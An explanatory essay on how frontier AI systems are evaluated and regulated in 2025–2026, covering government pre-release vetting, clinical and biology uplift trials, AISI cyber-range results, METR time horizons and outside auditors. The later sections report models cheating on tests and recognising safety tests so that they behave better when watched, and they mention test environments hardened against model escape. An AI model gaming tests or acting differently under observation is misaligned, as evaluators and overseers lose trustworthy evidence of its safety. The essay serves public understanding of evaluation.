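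Prabhakar wanted the measurements so that people could judge whether a system was safe enough to use, while Kratsios wanted the science without that mission. But a test is valid only for a particular question. To establish that a test measures help with bioweapons, someone has to decide what counts as help, run the test on capable models and compare the scores with what people manage to do. Those steps already amount to a safety evaluation.

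CAISI's own work suggests that measurement is hard to separate from safety. It has compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, including on how easily attackers can hijack them, and it helped analyze Gray Swan's hijacking contest. It has also studied models that cheat in tests, a pure measurement problem that matters mostly because people use the tests to judge what a model can safely do.

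### Government access before release

Trump returned to the subject with an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmarking process, in collaboration with officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency. The order relies on measuring dangerous capabilities directly, whereas Biden's drafters had used a count of operations as a stand-in for them. This approach depends on someone now being able to make those measurements.

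GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the framework can't be used as a basis for licensing or preclearance. That soon looked doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

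If Lawfare is right, the United States now has something like the veto that Carpenter thinks drug trials depend on, but not the published rules from which a drug company learns what it has to show. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a public test for cyberattack skills could end up in a model's training data, and a public test for bioweapons knowledge might itself be dangerous. But other laboratories can't repeat a classified benchmark or find mistakes in it. Prabhakar complained that the science was young, and young sciences mostly improve when outsiders check the work.

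Illinois has taken a more open route with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Like Biden's drafters, the legislators set a deadline before the methods were mature, although they allowed more time. How well the audits work will depend on what the auditors have to judge. They can already check whether a company ran the tests it said it would and reported the results honestly. If they also have to judge whether those tests show that a model is safe, they will need much of the science that Prabhakar wanted the government to fund.

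## What studies and testing practice of 2025 and 2026 show

The best evidence that people can test an AI system to a medical standard comes from medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the other kind, in which software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists with their decisions.

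Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet that January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. To calculate these percentages, the researchers had to account for the cancers that screening missed, so they also counted those that doctors diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

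Even in a trial of this size, the number of cancers is small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, or roughly 240 cancers against 200. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = .052), and the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

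The trial supports the hopeful half of Prabhakar's argument. The researchers didn't have to explain how the software recognizes a tumor to learn that screening with it finds more of them. But they could test it this way because it performs only one task. The AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Sarah Myers West, who co-directs that policy research center, thinks the industry has relied too much on general benchmarks and wants separate evaluations for the many things people do with AI.

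### When a trial finds no difference

A second randomized trial examined a danger of AI rather than a benefit. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices do biology in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The two groups started with nearly the same laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale, so uneven random assignment probably doesn't explain the result.

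How reassuring this is depends on the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose 5 percent of novices would finish a hard set of tasks without AI. With about 76 people in each group, the rate with AI would have to reach about 20 percent for the trial to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If AI doubled the rate to 10 percent, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about one time in five. For an easier task that half of the novices could do unaided, the rate with AI would have to reach about 72 percent for the same 80 percent chance of detection.

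The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence that the models made no difference. A doubling would matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger benefit from AI on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, and often brought them close to or above the level of human experts. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices did about equally well with and without AI. The two studies differ in more than the setting, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to laboratory work. Still, someone who had seen only the computer results could easily have overestimated how much the models would help in a real laboratory.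 Researchers found this validity problem only because someone paid for the slower, more expensive laboratory test.

A slow trial also goes out of date. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, and by April British government testers were examining Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than any available when the novices were at work. A trial of older models can't settle whether newer ones help novices in the laboratory.

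### Breaking into a simulated company

Capability tests are quicker because they check only whether a model can do something at all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models jointly with the American institute in 2024, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

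AISI's staff had not planted a way into the network, and the models started with a connection to it but no login details. Their goal was to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's main administrator account. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

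The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

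The result is still meaningful because the models got in without human help, by a route that nobody had prepared for them. But the test doesn't show whether they could have done it without the router mistake, with a security team watching, or in the version that OpenAI's customers use.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much harder to interpret. AISI says that better software around a model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve results, so a model that fails in one setup might succeed in another. Results also vary by chance. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures, and might have reported that the model couldn't do it.

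Graded tests give more information than a pass or fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports scores for attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Irregular and AISI therefore agree on which model is the stronger attacker, which is a good sign for both tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may reflect difficulty for people more than difficulty for models.

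### Tests that models outgrow

AISI had expected its hardest network to hold out "for a lot longer," according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (five hours is presumably the time for one of the faster runs). The institute had underestimated progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

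METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has the same trouble with software tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update, which adds much longer tasks. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

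Part of the difficulty is that test tasks have to get longer as models improve. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a suite that tops out at eight hours needs 64-hour tasks a year later to serve the same purpose. Evaluators also have to time skilled people on those tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labor and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

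Realistic testing is expensive in cybersecurity too. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), one tester said his team would have to buy serious unpublished flaws to check whether models can exploit them. He said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, all of the $10 million that Congress allowed the American institute in 2024 would have bought between 100 and 200 flaws.

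Some tasks are also hard to score, and more money doesn't solve that. A program can check whether code runs, but judging whether a research plan is any good takes an expert, and experts disagree. Some of METR's newer tasks require this kind of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

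If AI can't yet design a decent evaluation, that is a little reassuring about the limits of the models but rather discouraging for testers. AI now does much of the coding that goes into making better models, so it would be helping developers more than evaluators.

### Cheating, and noticing the test

Everything so far assumes that a model's behavior in tests is representative of its behavior elsewhere. Two findings from the past two years weaken that assumption.

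The first is that models cheat by getting the score without doing the task it is supposed to measure. The American center, CAISI, has studied this in AI agents, and METR found many cases when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. That is a costly error for a company choosing a coding tool, but it at least leads a safety tester to be too cautious rather than too lax.

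The second finding is worse for safety testing, because the error is in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in late 2026 that its newer models recognize safety tests more often, and a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. In some cases the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, and such employees are among the people who test models most. The effects were small on average, but with these users the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical, according to Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

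Medicine has a similar problem. Patients who know they are getting the real drug may report feeling better, so researchers hide who gets it. AI testers would have to hide the test from the system they are testing, which keeps getting better at detecting cues in its surroundings.

They have had some success checking for it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also turned up the cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions raised METR's confidence further. But the method relies on models writing down what they have noticed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognized the user, and that in newer models this is "no longer visible."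 He added that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample a model's behavior when it has no cue that it is being observed. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did something close to this when they replayed past ChatGPT conversations. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help people anticipate new problems. He seems right, but sampling can still show whether a model behaves as well in ordinary use as it did in the tests, so testers need both sampling and tests.

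### Outside evaluators

Fixing these problems is increasingly the job of outside evaluators, and reporting in September and October 2026 examined whether they can do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly prompted this reporting with an essay on 12 September in which he proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outsiders while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

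Krywko found no accepted standard for a rigorous audit, or even agreement about what an auditor needs to see. Chiodo told him that a million documents are as useless as none, because auditors mostly need access to people. But he worries that auditors with a desk and a badge will befriend the staff and find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

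The independence of outside evaluators is also disputed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that it takes no funding from the leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. Both sides have a point, because most people who know enough to find a problem in a frontier model learned it at the companies or from friends there.

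Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary from one prompt to the next. He blames a "performance-only view of the world." Some of the tests began as ways to market new models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was a high-access study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and possibly a safety reason, but readers still can't check METR's conclusions.

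METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This may be the best recent support for Prabhakar's view, because both groups had access to the evidence but lacked a settled way of drawing a conclusion from it. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem well.

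That fall, agencies led by the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance recommending independent testing. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, they also urged developers to strengthen the closed environments in which they test models so that the models can't escape. The field has made some progress since the spreadsheet of trick questions, but the need for such guidance is not entirely reassuring.

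### Which decisions the tests can support

The case that testing is good enough rests on decisions it has already informed. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, preliminary evaluations led OpenAI to say it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards more heavily. It didn't need a precise measurement for that, because being wrong would have meant some unnecessary work. AISI's later result supports the rating, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

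In each of those decisions, somebody became more careful because testers had found an ability or couldn't rule one out. Crude tests are good enough for this, and by the end of 2026 the tests were much less crude than the contest at DEF CON.

A decision to relax needs different evidence. A company that releases a model on the grounds that it can't help with an attack has to rely on failures like GPT-5.6 Sol's, which are the least informative results. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. One obvious way for that to happen would be for the public to take a clean result as proof of safety.

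The people who say that testing is falling behind have the stronger argument on these decisions, which are becoming more common. When models were weak, a company could say that its model was safe because it couldn't do much harm. A company can't say that about a model that can break into a hardened network for $168, so its release has to depend on the safeguards holding against people who want to get around them. AISI's test didn't measure whether they hold, because AISI ran it with the safeguards off. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, thinks that testing now also happens too late. He told Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm," since a capable model can do damage inside the company that is building it. If he is right, evaluators need to start during training, when the model changes from week to week.
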